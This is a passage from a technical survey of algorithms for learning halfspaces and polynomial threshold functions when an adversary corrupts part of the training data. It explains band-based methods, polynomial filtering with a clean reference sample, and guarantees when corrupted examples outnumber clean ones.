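Narrowing the band can raise the share of corrupted examples in it, because the adversary can put all its examples inside. If η is 0.01 and the band holds 10% of the clean inputs, then out of 1,000 examples the band contains about 99 clean ones and up to 10 corrupted ones, so up to about 9% of it is corrupted. If the band holds 2% of the clean inputs, the corrupted share can reach 34%, and at 1% it can reach half. The adversary can then present every input in the band with both labels equally often, and no learner can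 determine which label is right.

Each round succeeds if the corrupted share p of the band is below some constant. The proof compares the loss of the true classifier with that of the classifier the learner chooses.

- On clean examples in the band, the true classifier has a positive loss only within distance τ of its own hyperplane, and the loss there is at most 1. If τ is a small fraction of b, this affects a small fraction of the band, so the average loss is small.
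- Corrupted examples add at most about p + K√p to the average loss of any candidate. This follows from the variance limit in step 3 and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. K depends on the ratio of √(b² + r²) to τ, which stays constant because all three shrink together.

The learner's chosen classifier has a weighted loss no larger than the true classifier's. If p is small enough, the chosen classifier's loss on the clean examples in the band is therefore also small. Each mistake has a loss of at least 1, so the chosen classifier misclassifies only a small constant fraction of the band.

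The overall error is the error rate inside the band times the band's share of the inputs, plus the few mistakes outside the band. The band's share is proportional to b, so a constant error rate inside the band is enough to reduce the overall error by a constant factor in every round.

Since p is at most of order η/b, the rounds keep succeeding until b is a constant multiple of η. The error is then proportional to b, and hence to η. Without the variance limit, a single corrupted example could have a loss of order √d, and the same argument would give only an error bound of order √d·η.

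The table compares the efficient algorithms for malicious noise. Kearns and Li train repeatedly on small random subsamples, in the hope that one contains no corrupted examples. Adam Kalai and colleagues analysed plain averaging in 2005 and improved it by removing pairs of inputs that are suspiciously close together. The last column sets unknown constants to 1, so it shows only how the formulas compare.

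| Method | Clean inputs | Order of the error | Value for η = 0.01, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsamples | Any distribution | dη, with log factors | Above 1 |
| Averaging | Uniform on a sphere | √d·η | 1 |
| Averaging without close pairs | Uniform on a sphere | d^(1/4)·η, with log factors | 0.18 |
| Averaging after outlier removal (Klivans and colleagues) | Uniform on a sphere | √η, with log factors | 0.32 |
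| The same with boosting | Log-concave | η^(1/3), with log factors | 0.95 |
| Shrinking band (Awasthi and colleagues) | Log-concave | η | 0.01 |

On these figures, the 2009 filter improves on the removal of close pairs only above roughly 130,000 dimensions. Its error hardly depends on d, but it scales with the square root of η. The shrinking band avoids both this square root and the dependence on d that comes with removing close pairs.

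Awasthi and colleagues prove that some constant factor works but do not calculate it, so their theorem does not establish whether the error at η = 0.01 is 2% or too large to be useful. For label noise, Amit Daniely combined the band with polynomial regression in 2015 and brought the factor as close to 1 as desired. The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues also requires the true hyperplane to pass through the mean of the inputs, and the inputs to have variance 1 in every direction. Later work removed the first condition. To meet the second, a user must first estimate the covariance matrix, and corrupted data can distort that estimate.

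### Fewer examples, and nasty noise

The learner needs labels only for inputs in the band, so the method suits problems in which inputs are easier to obtain than labels. The number of labels grows only with a power of log(1/error).

The original analysis, however, requires a number of inputs that grows as d³. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) proves that essentially the same algorithm needs only about d divided by the target error, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000 and an error of 1%, this is a million times a logarithmic factor, whereas d³ alone is a trillion. Fewer inputs are enough because the conditions in step 3 hold for the clean points as soon as the largest eigenvalue of the average of the matrices xxᵀ is bounded. A standard inequality for sums of random matrices shows that this eigenvalue is bounded with only about d points.

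Shen also extends the guarantee to nasty noise, which is harder to handle because the adversary can delete clean examples from the band, so the remaining ones are no longer an independent sample. With η = 0.01 and a band that holds 10% of the inputs, the adversary can delete a tenth of the clean points there and insert as many corrupted ones. In the analysis, Shen adds the deleted points back to the remaining clean ones. Together they form an independent sample, and the deleted points are a small share of it. The weighted hinge loss on the corrupted data therefore stays close to the loss on the original clean data for every candidate, and the error remains of order η.

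The result assumes a slightly relaxed version of nasty noise, in which the learner requests a new batch of examples in each round and the adversary corrupts an η fraction of each batch. In the usual model, the learner receives all its data at once. Shen therefore does not consider the result strictly comparable with single-batch guarantees. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* gives a single-batch guarantee with error of the same order for Gaussian inputs, and also covers polynomial threshold functions and intersections of halfspaces.

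### Small errors at a constant noise rate

All these guarantees give an error that grows with η. Kearns and Li's limit of η/(1 − η) makes this unavoidable for learners that must handle inputs arbitrarily close to the true hyperplane. If every input is at least some fixed distance from the hyperplane, the error can be much smaller than η.

A gap between the data and the hyperplane is not enough by itself for the usual methods to tolerate much noise. In *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, Long and Servedio assume that every clean input lies at least a distance γ, the margin, from the true hyperplane. They prove that an algorithm that minimises a convex loss can then tolerate a noise rate of at most order γ times the target error. Their own algorithm, which does not minimise a convex loss, improves on this by a factor of √log(1/γ).

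Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, assumes a margin and requires the clean inputs to come from at most 64 equally large log-concave clusters, each with variance at most 1/d in every direction. With enough data, the learner can then reach any target error at a fixed malicious noise rate. The algorithm computes weights as in step 3 above and minimises the weighted hinge loss once, without using a band.

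The proof uses the fact that the gradient of the loss is zero at the minimum. Suppose the resulting classifier gets some clean input wrong. Because the clusters are dense, many other clean examples lie about as far on the wrong side of the hyperplane. Each of them contributes a term to the gradient that moves the hyperplane towards the correct position, with size at least γ times the example's weight. The corrupted examples would have to cancel these terms for the gradient to be zero, but the limit on the weighted variance prevents that, so the classifier must get the input right.

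The assumptions are very strong. The margin must be at least 16 ln(2/error)/√d, which for a target error of 1% is about 85 times the largest standard deviation a cluster may have in any direction. Each cluster therefore lies entirely on one side of the hyperplane and far from it. Each also contains at least 1/64 of the data.

The noise rate can be at most 2⁻³², or about one example in four billion. Shen made little effort to optimise this number but states that the approach cannot bring it close to one half. The theorem is valuable because the tolerated noise rate no longer shrinks with the target error. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2025) obtains a similar result for halfspaces that depend on only s of the d coordinates, using on the order of s² log⁵ d examples.

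### The Boolean hypercube

Many datasets consist of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a word occurs in a message. The simplest model for them is the uniform distribution on the Boolean hypercube, where each of the d coordinates of an input is −1 or +1 with equal probability. None of the band methods work on the hypercube, because they rely on two properties of continuous distributions.

On the hypercube, the share of inputs in a band around a halfspace's boundary is not always proportional to the band's width. If the halfspace labels inputs by the sign of x₁ + x₂, half of all inputs lie exactly on the boundary, so even the narrowest band contains at least half the data. A narrow band is empty if the halfspace uses the sign of x₁ alone, because no inputs lie within distance 1 of that boundary.

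The other property is that hyperplanes at a small angle to each other disagree on few inputs. The weight vectors (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) are about half a degree apart. For Gaussian inputs, the two classifiers disagree 0.3% of the time. On the hypercube, the coordinate with the larger weight always determines the output, so one classifier outputs x₁ and the other x₂, and they disagree on half of all inputs.

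*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first algorithm for this problem that tolerates nasty noise and runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Earlier algorithms were slower even for label noise. One took time exponential in a power of 1/ε, and a faster one took time 2^O(log³(1/ε)), with a weaker error guarantee.

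The new algorithm treats large and small weights separately. It relies on the critical index lemma, a structural result about halfspaces on the hypercube, and handles both of the lemma's cases. For any number k, a halfspace either is close to one that uses only k coordinates, or has fewer than k heavy weights, with the rest small and of roughly similar size.

To find the influential coordinates, the learner averages yxᵢ over the sample for each coordinate i and keeps the k coordinates whose averages are largest in absolute value. Without noise, the order of these averages matches the order of the absolute weights. Since yxᵢ is always −1 or +1, an adversary that controls a fraction η of the examples can shift each average by at most 2η, so no filter is necessary. The learner may still choose some wrong coordinates, but there is always a halfspace that has its k largest weights in the chosen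 positions and disagrees with the true one on at most a fraction of order kη of the inputs.

**Learning the heavy weights.** The many small weights together contribute a nearly Gaussian sum. Given only the heavy coordinates, the label is therefore random, and the probability that it is positive rises smoothly with the weighted sum of those coordinates. This is a generalised linear model, like logistic regression, and the learner fits it by minimising a convex loss.

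A linear classifier on the d-dimensional hypercube can have weights as large as about 2^(d log d). The running time of earlier methods was proportional to the size of the weights, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues found a method whose running time depends only on the logarithm of that size.

This step has no filter either. Because k does not depend on d, the fit needs few examples. At a low enough noise rate, a random sample of that size probably contains no corrupted example at all. Kearns and Li used the same idea in their subsamples. An adversary that sees the whole dataset might seem able to defeat it, but Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant proved in 2025 that such an adversary gains essentially nothing over one that must fix its corrupted distribution in advance. (The latter may also remove probability from the clean distribution, which Huber's model does not allow.)

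Learning the small weights involves all the remaining coordinates and needs too many examples to avoid corruption, so the algorithm uses a filter for this step. The filter removes examples until the average squared coordinate is bounded in every direction, and with high probability it removes at most a fraction 4η of the sample. The learner then drops inputs whose labels the heavy weights already determine, and minimises the hinge loss over the small weights. The hinge loss works because the weighted sum of the remaining coordinates is nearly Gaussian, so few inputs lie very close to the boundary.

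To handle the case where k coordinates are enough, the learner also uses linear programming to look for a halfspace on those coordinates that fits a small sample perfectly. The number of heavy weights is unknown, so the learner tries every value below k. It then keeps the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on a new sample.

The guaranteed error is of order OPT^(1/25) + ε for label noise and η^(1/49) + ε for nasty noise. The exponents are small mainly because of the step that must avoid corruption. It needs about k² examples, and wrongly chosen coordinates raise the share of misleading labels to about kη. The expected number of misleading labels is therefore about k³η, which must be small. To reach an error of ε, the proof sets k to about 1/ε⁸ for label noise and 1/ε¹⁶ for nasty noise, so the noise rate must be below roughly ε²⁵ and ε⁴⁹, respectively.

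These bounds are not useful at realistic noise rates. Even with the constant factor set to 1, a noise rate of 0.01 gives an error bound of about 0.83 for label noise (0.01^(1/25)) and 0.91 for nasty noise (0.01^(1/49)), both worse than the 0.5 error of a coin toss. The bound for label noise falls below 0.5 only when the noise rate is under 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 in 100 million. For nasty noise, the rate must be under 2⁻⁴⁹, so a dataset with even one corrupted example would need more than 500 trillion examples.

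Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the 25 could perhaps be improved. For nasty noise, a filter that also bounds higher moments would bring the exponent close to 1/25, but the running time would be of order d^(4r), where 2r is the highest moment the filter controls.

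## Polynomial filtering for richer classes of classifiers

The algorithms so far learn a single hyperplane, but many useful rules need more than one. For example, a bank might approve a loan only if the applicant passes ten linear tests on income, debt and so on. This rule is an intersection of ten halfspaces, one for each test. A polynomial threshold function labels an input by the sign of a polynomial, so its boundary can be curved, like an ellipse. For yes-or-no attributes, theorists also study both small circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates and monotone functions. In a monotone function, changing an attribute from −1 to +1 never turns a positive label negative.

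These classes have no single hyperplane around which to place a band, but under well-behaved input distributions, polynomials of fairly low degree approximate all of them on average. A polynomial is linear in its coefficients, so a learner can fit one by convex optimisation and use its sign as the classifier.

### Polynomial regression under label noise

Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, showed that this works when the adversary changes only labels. Their algorithm has three steps.

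1. Expand each input into the list of all products of its coordinates up to some degree ℓ. For two coordinates and degree 2, the list is 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂².
2. By linear programming, find the polynomial p of degree at most ℓ that minimises the average of |p(x) − y| over the training set.
3. Find the threshold t between −1 and 1 for which the sign of p(x) − t makes the fewest mistakes on the training set, and output that classifier.

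With the best threshold t, the fraction of mistakes is at most half the average absolute error. If t is chosen uniformly at random, the classifier mislabels an example only when t falls between p(x) and y, which happens with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2. The best t makes no more mistakes than a random t does on average.

Let f be the best classifier in the class, which disagrees with a fraction OPT of the labels, and suppose some polynomial p* of degree ℓ differs from f by at most ε on average. Each label that disagrees with f adds at most 2 to |p*(x) − y|, so the average absolute error of p* is at most 2·OPT + ε. The fitted polynomial's error is no larger, so the classifier mislabels at most a fraction OPT + ε/2 of the training set. The remaining ε/2 covers the difference between the training set and the true distribution.

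Using squared error instead of absolute error would give a weaker result, because flipping a label changes (p(x) − y)² by 4|p(x)|, which can be large, but changes |p(x) − y| by at most 2. For a squared-error version on the Boolean hypercube, Kalai and colleagues prove an error of at most 8·OPT + ε.

The degree ℓ determines the running time, because d coordinates have roughly d^ℓ products when d is large. Even simple classifiers can need a high degree. Suppose the input is a single Gaussian number with variance 1 and the true label is its sign. The cubic with the smallest mean squared error is about 1.20x − 0.13x³, and its error is still 0.26. The error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√ℓ as the degree grows.

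### How one corrupted input breaks the fit

The first section showed that one corrupted input can reverse a cubic fitted by least squares, and using absolute errors instead does not remove this weakness. The cubic above falls to about −133 million at x = 1,000, which hardly matters on clean data because Gaussian inputs rarely exceed 3. But if an adversary places one example at that point in a training set of a million, the cubic's average absolute error rises by about 133. The proof above then fails because it requires a good polynomial to have a small error on the training set.

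Discarding inputs of unusual length would remove this example, but it does not solve the problem in general. On the hypercube, every input has the same length. Take the polynomial

(x₁ + … + x_d)²/d − 1

with d = 10,000. Its absolute value averages about 1 over random inputs, but at the input whose coordinates are all +1 it equals 9,999. A filter for polynomial regression therefore has to examine the values of polynomials, and there are infinitely many of them to check.

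### The first filter for polynomials

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart presented the first such filter for classification in *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise*. Their learner extends the averaging of the vectors yx by estimating the average of y·m(x) for every product m(x) of at most k coordinates. These averages, called the degree-k Chow parameters, completely determine a polynomial threshold function of degree k, so the learner searches for one with approximately the same averages.

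The filter limits the effect of corrupted inputs on the averages. It searches for a polynomial of degree k whose average square on the sample is too large, rather than for a direction with too much variance. The search is again an eigenvalue computation, but it requires at least approximate values for the true averages of all products of up to 2k coordinates. When the filter finds such a polynomial, it removes the points at which the polynomial is far too large and repeats the search. For Gaussian inputs, the remaining error in the Chow parameters is of order η·log(1/η)^(k/2).

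Recovering a classifier from its Chow parameters loses much accuracy. The guaranteed error is of order η^(1/(k+1)), up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on k. With η = 0.01 and all other factors set to 1, this is 0.22 for k = 2 and 0.40 for k = 4. No method that uses only the Chow parameters can do much better, because two polynomial threshold functions of degree k can have Chow parameters that differ by only about η and still disagree on a fraction η^(1/k) of inputs.

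For an intersection of k halfspaces under Gaussian inputs, the learner uses the Chow parameters of degree 1 and 2 to reduce the dimension. The label depends on only k directions of the input. In any direction perpendicular to these, the label is uncorrelated with every polynomial in the input's coordinate along that direction. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart prove an approximate converse, that if the label is nearly uncorrelated with every quadratic in some direction, it hardly depends on that direction. The learner can therefore keep only directions that show a correlation. It needs at most k + 1 of them, and it finds the intersection by brute force in the small space they span.

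These algorithms take time polynomial in d for fixed k, but their error is much larger than η. Polynomial regression has nearly the lowest possible error under label noise, but it is slow and is not robust to corrupted inputs.

### Hypercontractive inputs and a reference sample

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter followed by polynomial regression reaches error 2η + ε under nasty noise, for any class that low-degree polynomials approximate in mean square. Many researchers had believed that such approximations help only against label noise.

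Two algorithms from 2024 had come close, but they required a stronger kind of approximation called sandwiching, in which one polynomial lies above the classifier and another lies below it at every input, including corrupted ones. An ordinary approximation is accurate only on average over clean inputs, so it can be arbitrarily bad wherever the adversary puts its examples.

The 2025 theorem assumes that the clean inputs are hypercontractive, which means that polynomials of low degree are rarely far larger than their average size. Formally, a distribution is A-hypercontractive if every polynomial p, of any degree ℓ, satisfies

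E|p(x)|^t ≤ (At)^(ℓt) · (E|p(x)|)^t for every t ≥ 2,

where E is the average over the distribution. (Each coordinate must also have a finite average size.) For t = 2, the condition limits the root mean square of p to (2A)^ℓ times its average absolute value.

All log-concave distributions, including Gaussians, and all distributions on the hypercube with independent coordinates are hypercontractive for a moderate A, but a distribution with rare, extreme inputs is not. Suppose x is −1 or +1 except one time in a million, when it is a million times larger. The average of |x| is about 2, but its root mean square is about 1,000, so A must be at least 250. The required number of examples grows with A^(4ℓ), so the guarantee is useless when A is this large.

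The filter also needs a reference sample of clean, unlabelled inputs from the true distribution. It uses this sample to estimate how large each polynomial should be.

### The algorithm step by step

The filter does not use the labels. It takes the training inputs, the reference sample, a degree ℓ, an accuracy α, and a number R ≥ 1 that controls how selective it is. Let m be the size of the original clean sample, which under nasty noise is also the size of the training set.

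1. Define a family of polynomials of degree at most ℓ. A polynomial belongs to it if, over the reference sample, its absolute value averages at most α/(2R) and its square averages at most 2(2A)^(2ℓ).
2. Discard every training input at which some polynomial in the family exceeds a very large bound B, of order d^(ℓ/2)/√α when ℓ and A are fixed.
3. Among all polynomials in the family, find the one with the largest sum over the remaining training inputs. Call it p₁. If the sum is at most αm, stop and return the remaining inputs.
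4. Otherwise find the smallest threshold τ that satisfies the following condition. The number of remaining training inputs with |p₁(x)| > τ, divided by m, must be at least R times the share of reference inputs with |p₁(x)| > τ, plus a tiny margin Δ = α/(2B).
5. Remove every training input with |p₁(x)| > τ, and return to step 3.

The search in step 3 is a convex program, even though it covers infinitely many polynomials, because its objective is linear in the coefficients and the conditions in step 1 define a convex set. The program has about d^ℓ variables.

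To see what one round does in the hypercube example, suppose an adversary replaces 1% of a million inputs in 10,000 dimensions with the input whose coordinates are all +1. Let R be 2 and α be 0.04, so that a polynomial in the family may average at most 0.01 in absolute value. The polynomial from that example belongs to the family once we multiply it by 0.0103. The scaled polynomial equals about 103 at the planted inputs, which raises its average over the training set to about 1.03. The filter cannot stop because this average is far above α.

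If the search returns this polynomial, the filter finds the smallest threshold beyond which the training set has twice the normal share of inputs. That threshold corresponds to a coordinate sum of about 258 in absolute value, which about 1% of clean inputs exceed. The filter removes all 10,000 planted inputs and about 9,800 clean ones.

With R = 10, the filter would lose only about 1,100 clean inputs. But a larger R lowers the limit α/(2R) in step 1, so the filter controls only polynomials with smaller averages. For learning under nasty noise, R = 2 is enough. A much larger R lets the same filter handle training sets in which most examples are corrupted.

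### What the filter guarantees

Klivans and colleagues prove two properties, each of which holds with high probability if both samples are large enough.

- The number of clean inputs that the filter removes is at most 1/R times the total number it removes, plus αm/2.
- For any fixed polynomial of degree at most ℓ whose absolute value averages at most α/(4R) over the true distribution, the sum over the inputs that remain is at most αm.

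The proof first has to show that step 4 can always find a threshold. The average of |p₁(x)| equals the area under its tail curve, which gives the share of inputs with |p₁(x)| > τ for each τ. Suppose no threshold met the condition. The tail for the training inputs would then lie below R times the tail for the reference inputs, plus Δ, at every τ. After step 2, no remaining input exceeds B, so we only need to compare the areas from 0 to B. The reference tail has an area of at most α/(2R), so the area for the training inputs would be less than

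R · α/(2R) + Δ · B = α/2 + α/2 = α.

But the filter reaches step 4 only if the sum of p₁ exceeds αm, which is a contradiction. Every round therefore removes at least one input, so the number of rounds is at most the number of inputs.

The limit on lost clean inputs holds because the original clean sample and the reference sample come from the same distribution. If both are large enough, their tails nearly agree for all polynomials of degree ℓ at once, and the margin Δ covers the difference. When the share of training inputs beyond a threshold is at least R times the reference share, at most one in R of the inputs beyond that threshold can be clean. Adding up the losses over all rounds gives the fraction 1/R. Step 2 accounts for the extra αm/2, since a clean input rarely exceeds B for any polynomial in the family.

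For the other guarantee, hypercontractivity limits the average square of any polynomial with a small average absolute value. With high probability over the reference sample, such a polynomial therefore meets both conditions in step 1 and belongs to the family. When the filter stops, every polynomial in the family, including this one, has a sum of at most αm.

### From the filtered data to error 2η + ε

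To learn a classifier, the algorithm filters the training inputs, restores the labels of those that remain, and runs the polynomial regression described above. The proof must show that a good polynomial still has small absolute error on the filtered data.

Let f be the true classifier and p a polynomial of degree ℓ whose mean squared distance from f is at most a small constant times ε⁴. Since f(x) is always −1 or +1, its square is 1, and

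p² − 1 = p² − f² = (p − f)(p + f).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of |p² − 1| on clean inputs is at most the root mean square of p − f times that of p + f. The first factor is of order ε² and the second is about 2, so the average is of order ε². Since p² − 1 is a polynomial of degree 2ℓ, the learner runs the filter at that degree, with R = 2 and α of order ε². The filter guarantees that the sum of p² − 1 over the remaining inputs is at most cε²m, where the constant c can be chosen as small as needed for the proof.

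Many corrupted examples may survive. Suppose they number sm, for some s ≤ η. The clean survivors contribute at least −cε²m to the sum, so the corrupted ones contribute at most 2cε²m. The sum of p² over the corrupted survivors is therefore at most (s + 2cε²)m. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the sum of |p| over them is at most

√(s(s + 2cε²)) · m ≤ (s + ε√(2cs)) · m.

The absolute error |p(x) − y| is at most |p(x)| + 1, so the corrupted examples that survive filtering add at most 2sm, plus a small multiple of εm, to the total absolute error of p. An adversary could do the same damage by flipping sm labels, so after filtering, a corrupted input is on average no worse than a wrong label, which polynomial regression can tolerate.

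The argument works only if the average of p² stays very close to 1. If the filter only kept it below 2, p² could sum to about m over the corrupted survivors, and |p| could sum to √s·m. For s = 0.01 this is 0.1m, ten times as much as before, and the final error would be of order √η. Earlier filters controlled only squares or other non-negative polynomials, but the 2025 filter also controls polynomials that take both signs, such as p² − 1.

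It remains to count mistakes on the original clean sample. Let rm be the number of corrupted examples that the filter removed, so that r + s is at most η. The classifier can go wrong in three places:

- on clean examples that survived, where it makes at most sm mistakes, because of the regression bound;
- on clean examples that the filter removed, which number at most rm, since R = 2 means that at most half of what it removes is clean;
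- on clean examples that the adversary deleted, which number at most ηm.

Each of the first two limits also has a small term proportional to εm. The total is at most (s + r + η + ε)m, which is at most (2η + ε)m. With enough data, the error on fresh inputs is nearly the same.

The term 2η matches the limit for deterministic classifiers given in the first section. The algorithm does not require η as an input. If no classifier in the class fits the clean labels perfectly, the guarantee becomes 2η + ε plus the lowest error of any classifier in the class on clean data.

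### Running times

The table compares running times that Klivans and colleagues state or that follow from their degree bounds. It omits constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents. The inputs are Gaussian for intersections, polynomial threshold functions and convex sets, and uniform on the hypercube for circuits and monotone functions.

| Class | Label noise, error OPT + ε | Nasty noise, error 2η + ε | Earlier results for nasty noise |
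|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces | d^(log k/ε⁴) | d^(log k/ε⁸) | d^(k⁶/ε⁴), error 4η + ε; polynomial in d, error k^(4/11)·η^(1/11) + ε |
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree k | d^(k²/ε⁴) | d^(k²/ε⁸) | Polynomial in d^k and 1/ε, error k²·η^(1/(k+1)) + ε |
| Circuits of depth t and size s | d^((log s)^(t−1)·log(1/ε)) | d^((log s)^(t−1)·log(1/ε)) | d^((log s)^O(t)·log(1/ε)), error 2η + ε |
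| Monotone functions | 2^(√d/ε²) | 2^(√d/ε⁸) | None |
| Convex sets | 2^(√d/ε⁴) | 2^(√d/ε⁸) | None |

For a fixed ε, the running times under nasty noise have the same form as those under label noise. Their exponent for intersections of k halfspaces grows with log k, whereas the 2024 algorithm's grows with k⁶. The 2017 algorithm is much faster than either, but its error bound for intersections is of little use. Even with k and all constants set to 1, the bound is 0.66 at η = 0.01, which is worse than random guessing, and a bound of 10% would require η = 10⁻¹¹.

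The exponents grow quickly as ε shrinks. Under label noise, polynomial regression needs a polynomial whose mean squared distance from the classifier is of order ε². The proof for nasty noise needs a distance of order ε⁴, because it must also keep p² − 1 small. For an intersection of k halfspaces, a mean squared distance of γ requires a degree of order log(k)/γ², so the degree is of order log(k)/ε⁴ under label noise and log(k)/ε⁸ under nasty noise.

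At ε = 0.1, with log k and the hidden constants set to 1, the learner would have to fit a polynomial of degree 1/ε⁸ = 100 million. With two input coordinates, this polynomial has about 5 × 10¹⁵ coefficients. With ten, it has about 3 × 10⁷³, which is more than any computer could store. On the hypercube, every function of d attributes is a polynomial of degree at most d, so a degree bound of 100 million would help only if there were more than 100 million attributes.

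For ε = 0.1, the paper's summary lists the running time for intersections as d^O(log k), with the factor of 100 million hidden in the O. If we ignore constants, the older exponent k⁶/ε⁴ is smaller at this ε for up to about five halfspaces, but that algorithm guarantees only 4η + ε.

The exponent for intersections is this large partly because of the method of proof. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to order log(k)/ε² by using a weighted version of the filter. At ε = 0.1, this suggests a degree of about 100. With ten input coordinates, a polynomial of that degree has about 5 × 10¹³ coefficients, which is still far too many for practical use.

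There is also evidence that the exponent must grow as ε shrinks. Under label noise, any statistical query algorithm for intersections of k halfspaces needs time at least d raised to a power of order √(log k)/ε. For polynomial threshold functions of degree k, the power is of order k²/ε². These bounds also hold for nasty noise if the clean labels may themselves be imperfect. For monotone functions, an exponent of order √d/ε is unavoidable even without noise, because the number of examples any learner needs already has an exponent of that order.

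The 2025 theorem requires an approximation with small mean squared error, whereas polynomial regression under label noise needs only a small average absolute error, which is a weaker condition. The 2026 paper proves that the weaker condition is also enough under nasty noise if the inputs are Gaussian or uniform on the hypercube, but the degree rises from ℓ to order ℓ²/ε⁴.

### Where a clean reference sample could come from

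If the true distribution is known exactly, as with a standard Gaussian or the uniform distribution on the hypercube, the learner can generate the reference sample by computer without extra data. With real data, the reference sample must be collected from inputs that the adversary has not touched. These inputs are easier to obtain than training examples because they need no labels, but the theorem requires about as many of them as training examples, and both numbers grow as d^(4ℓ).

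The reference sample must also come from the distribution on which the classifier will be used. Suppose a company takes its training set and reference sample from the same public website, and an adversary has planted the same 1% of inputs in both. The tails of every polynomial then agree, so the filter does not remove the planted inputs. Conversely, if the reference sample lacks a small group of people who appear in the training set, the filter may remove their examples as corrupted, much as the covariance filter removed people from Turkey in the genetic data.

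Iterative polynomial filtering compares whole tails, so it needs samples from the particular distribution, whereas the earlier filters need only a limit on the variance or a list of averages. Klivans and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm could work for a broad family of distributions without such samples. Algorithms of this kind exist for several problems with label noise and for some problems without labels.

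The filter can, however, detect some mismatches between the training inputs and the reference distribution. Suppose a user wants to tolerate training and reference distributions that differ on up to a fraction τ of their probability. The learner outputs no classifier if the filter removes more than a fraction τ + ε/2 of the training inputs. If the mismatch is at most τ, the learner outputs a classifier with high probability. Any classifier it outputs has an error of at most OPT + τ + ε on the distribution that produced the training set, even if that distribution is very different from the reference.

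This result requires sandwiching polynomials, which often have a much higher degree than ordinary approximations. But no earlier efficient method of this kind had reached nearly optimal error under an arbitrary fixed log-concave distribution, even for a single halfspace.

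## Training sets where corrupted examples outnumber clean ones

The guarantee of 2η + ε under nasty noise is vacuous once the adversary controls half the training set, since 2η is then 100%. Yet the same budget often buys either a small dataset of carefully checked examples or a much larger one in which most examples may be bad.

### Why a corrupted majority seems hopeless

Suppose half the points in a sample come from a distribution with mean μ, and an adversary draws the other half from a copy of that distribution shifted far away. No algorithm can tell from the sample which mean is μ, because the two distributions differ only in location. If only a fraction α of the points are clean, the adversary can create about 1/α well-separated clusters, as *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) notes, and any of them could be the clean one.

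Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, found two ways around this symmetry. One is list-decodable learning, which Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008. The algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate. Corrupted points that resemble the clean ones can bias an answer only slightly. Those that differ a lot from them form their own clusters, which add entries to the list without making the accurate one less accurate. If the clean distribution has variance at most σ² in every direction, one of the listed means has an error of order σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors. For α = 0.1, σ/√α is about 3.2σ in any dimension.

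The other way is to give the learner a small trusted sample that somebody has checked. About log m trusted points are enough to choose among m listed answers, because comparing two candidate means only requires looking at the points along the line that joins them. Without the untrusted data, the learner would need far more trusted points. In 10,000 dimensions, the average of k points with variance σ² in every direction has an error of about σ√(10,000/k), so reducing the error to 3.2σ takes about 1,000 points.

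An algorithm that needs k trusted points can work without them if it may return a list of candidate answers. It repeatedly picks k points at random from the untrusted data, treats them as trusted, and adds the resulting answer to the list. If a fraction α of the data is clean, all k points are clean with probability about α^k. For α = 0.1 and k = 3, a list of a few thousand answers very probably includes one for which all k points were clean.

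An estimate chosen from a list can be no more accurate than the list's best entry. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so learners that used a trusted sample to choose from those lists also had large errors.

### One classifier and a different target

For classification, Klivans and colleagues showed that the polynomial filter from the previous section can produce a single answer rather than a list, without any trusted labels. In their definition of heavy contamination, the adversary sees m clean labelled examples and adds arbitrary ones, bringing the total to at most Qm. It cannot remove clean examples, because learning from a sample with a large part removed is a different problem.

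The learner's target is an error of Q·opt_total + ε on the clean distribution, where opt_total is the lowest error of any classifier in the class on the whole corrupted set. Suppose there are 1,000 clean examples and 1,000 added ones, and the best classifier is wrong on 50 of the 2,000. Then Q is 2, opt_total is 2.5%, and the target is 5% plus ε. The target includes the factor Q because all 50 mistakes could fall on the 1,000 clean examples.

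If the adversary adds 9,000 examples instead and the best classifier still makes only 50 mistakes, Q rises to 10 and opt_total falls to 0.5%, so the target remains 5%. But if the adversary adds a copy of every clean example with the opposite label, every classifier is wrong on half the set, and the target is 100%, which any classifier meets. The guarantee is useful only when some classifier in the class fits nearly all the data, including the corrupted part.

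Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, note that ERM meets the target if the class is not too rich. In the first example, the classifier it returns makes at most 50 mistakes overall, and so at most 50 on the clean examples. As with nasty noise, the difficulty is finding such a classifier efficiently.

### Why no learner can beat half the target

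Suppose two classifiers f and g disagree on 5% of inputs, and one of them is the true classifier. Of the 1,000 clean examples, about 50 lie in the region of disagreement. The adversary adds a copy of each of these 50 with the opposite label, and its other 950 additions are exact copies of clean examples from outside the region. Every classifier now makes at least 50 mistakes, and f and g each make exactly 50, so the target is again 5%.

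For each input where f and g disagree, the learner sees both labels, and the dataset looks the same whether f or g is the true classifier. Whatever the learner outputs, its error if f is true and its error if g is true add up to at least 5%, so one of them is at least 2.5%, half the target.

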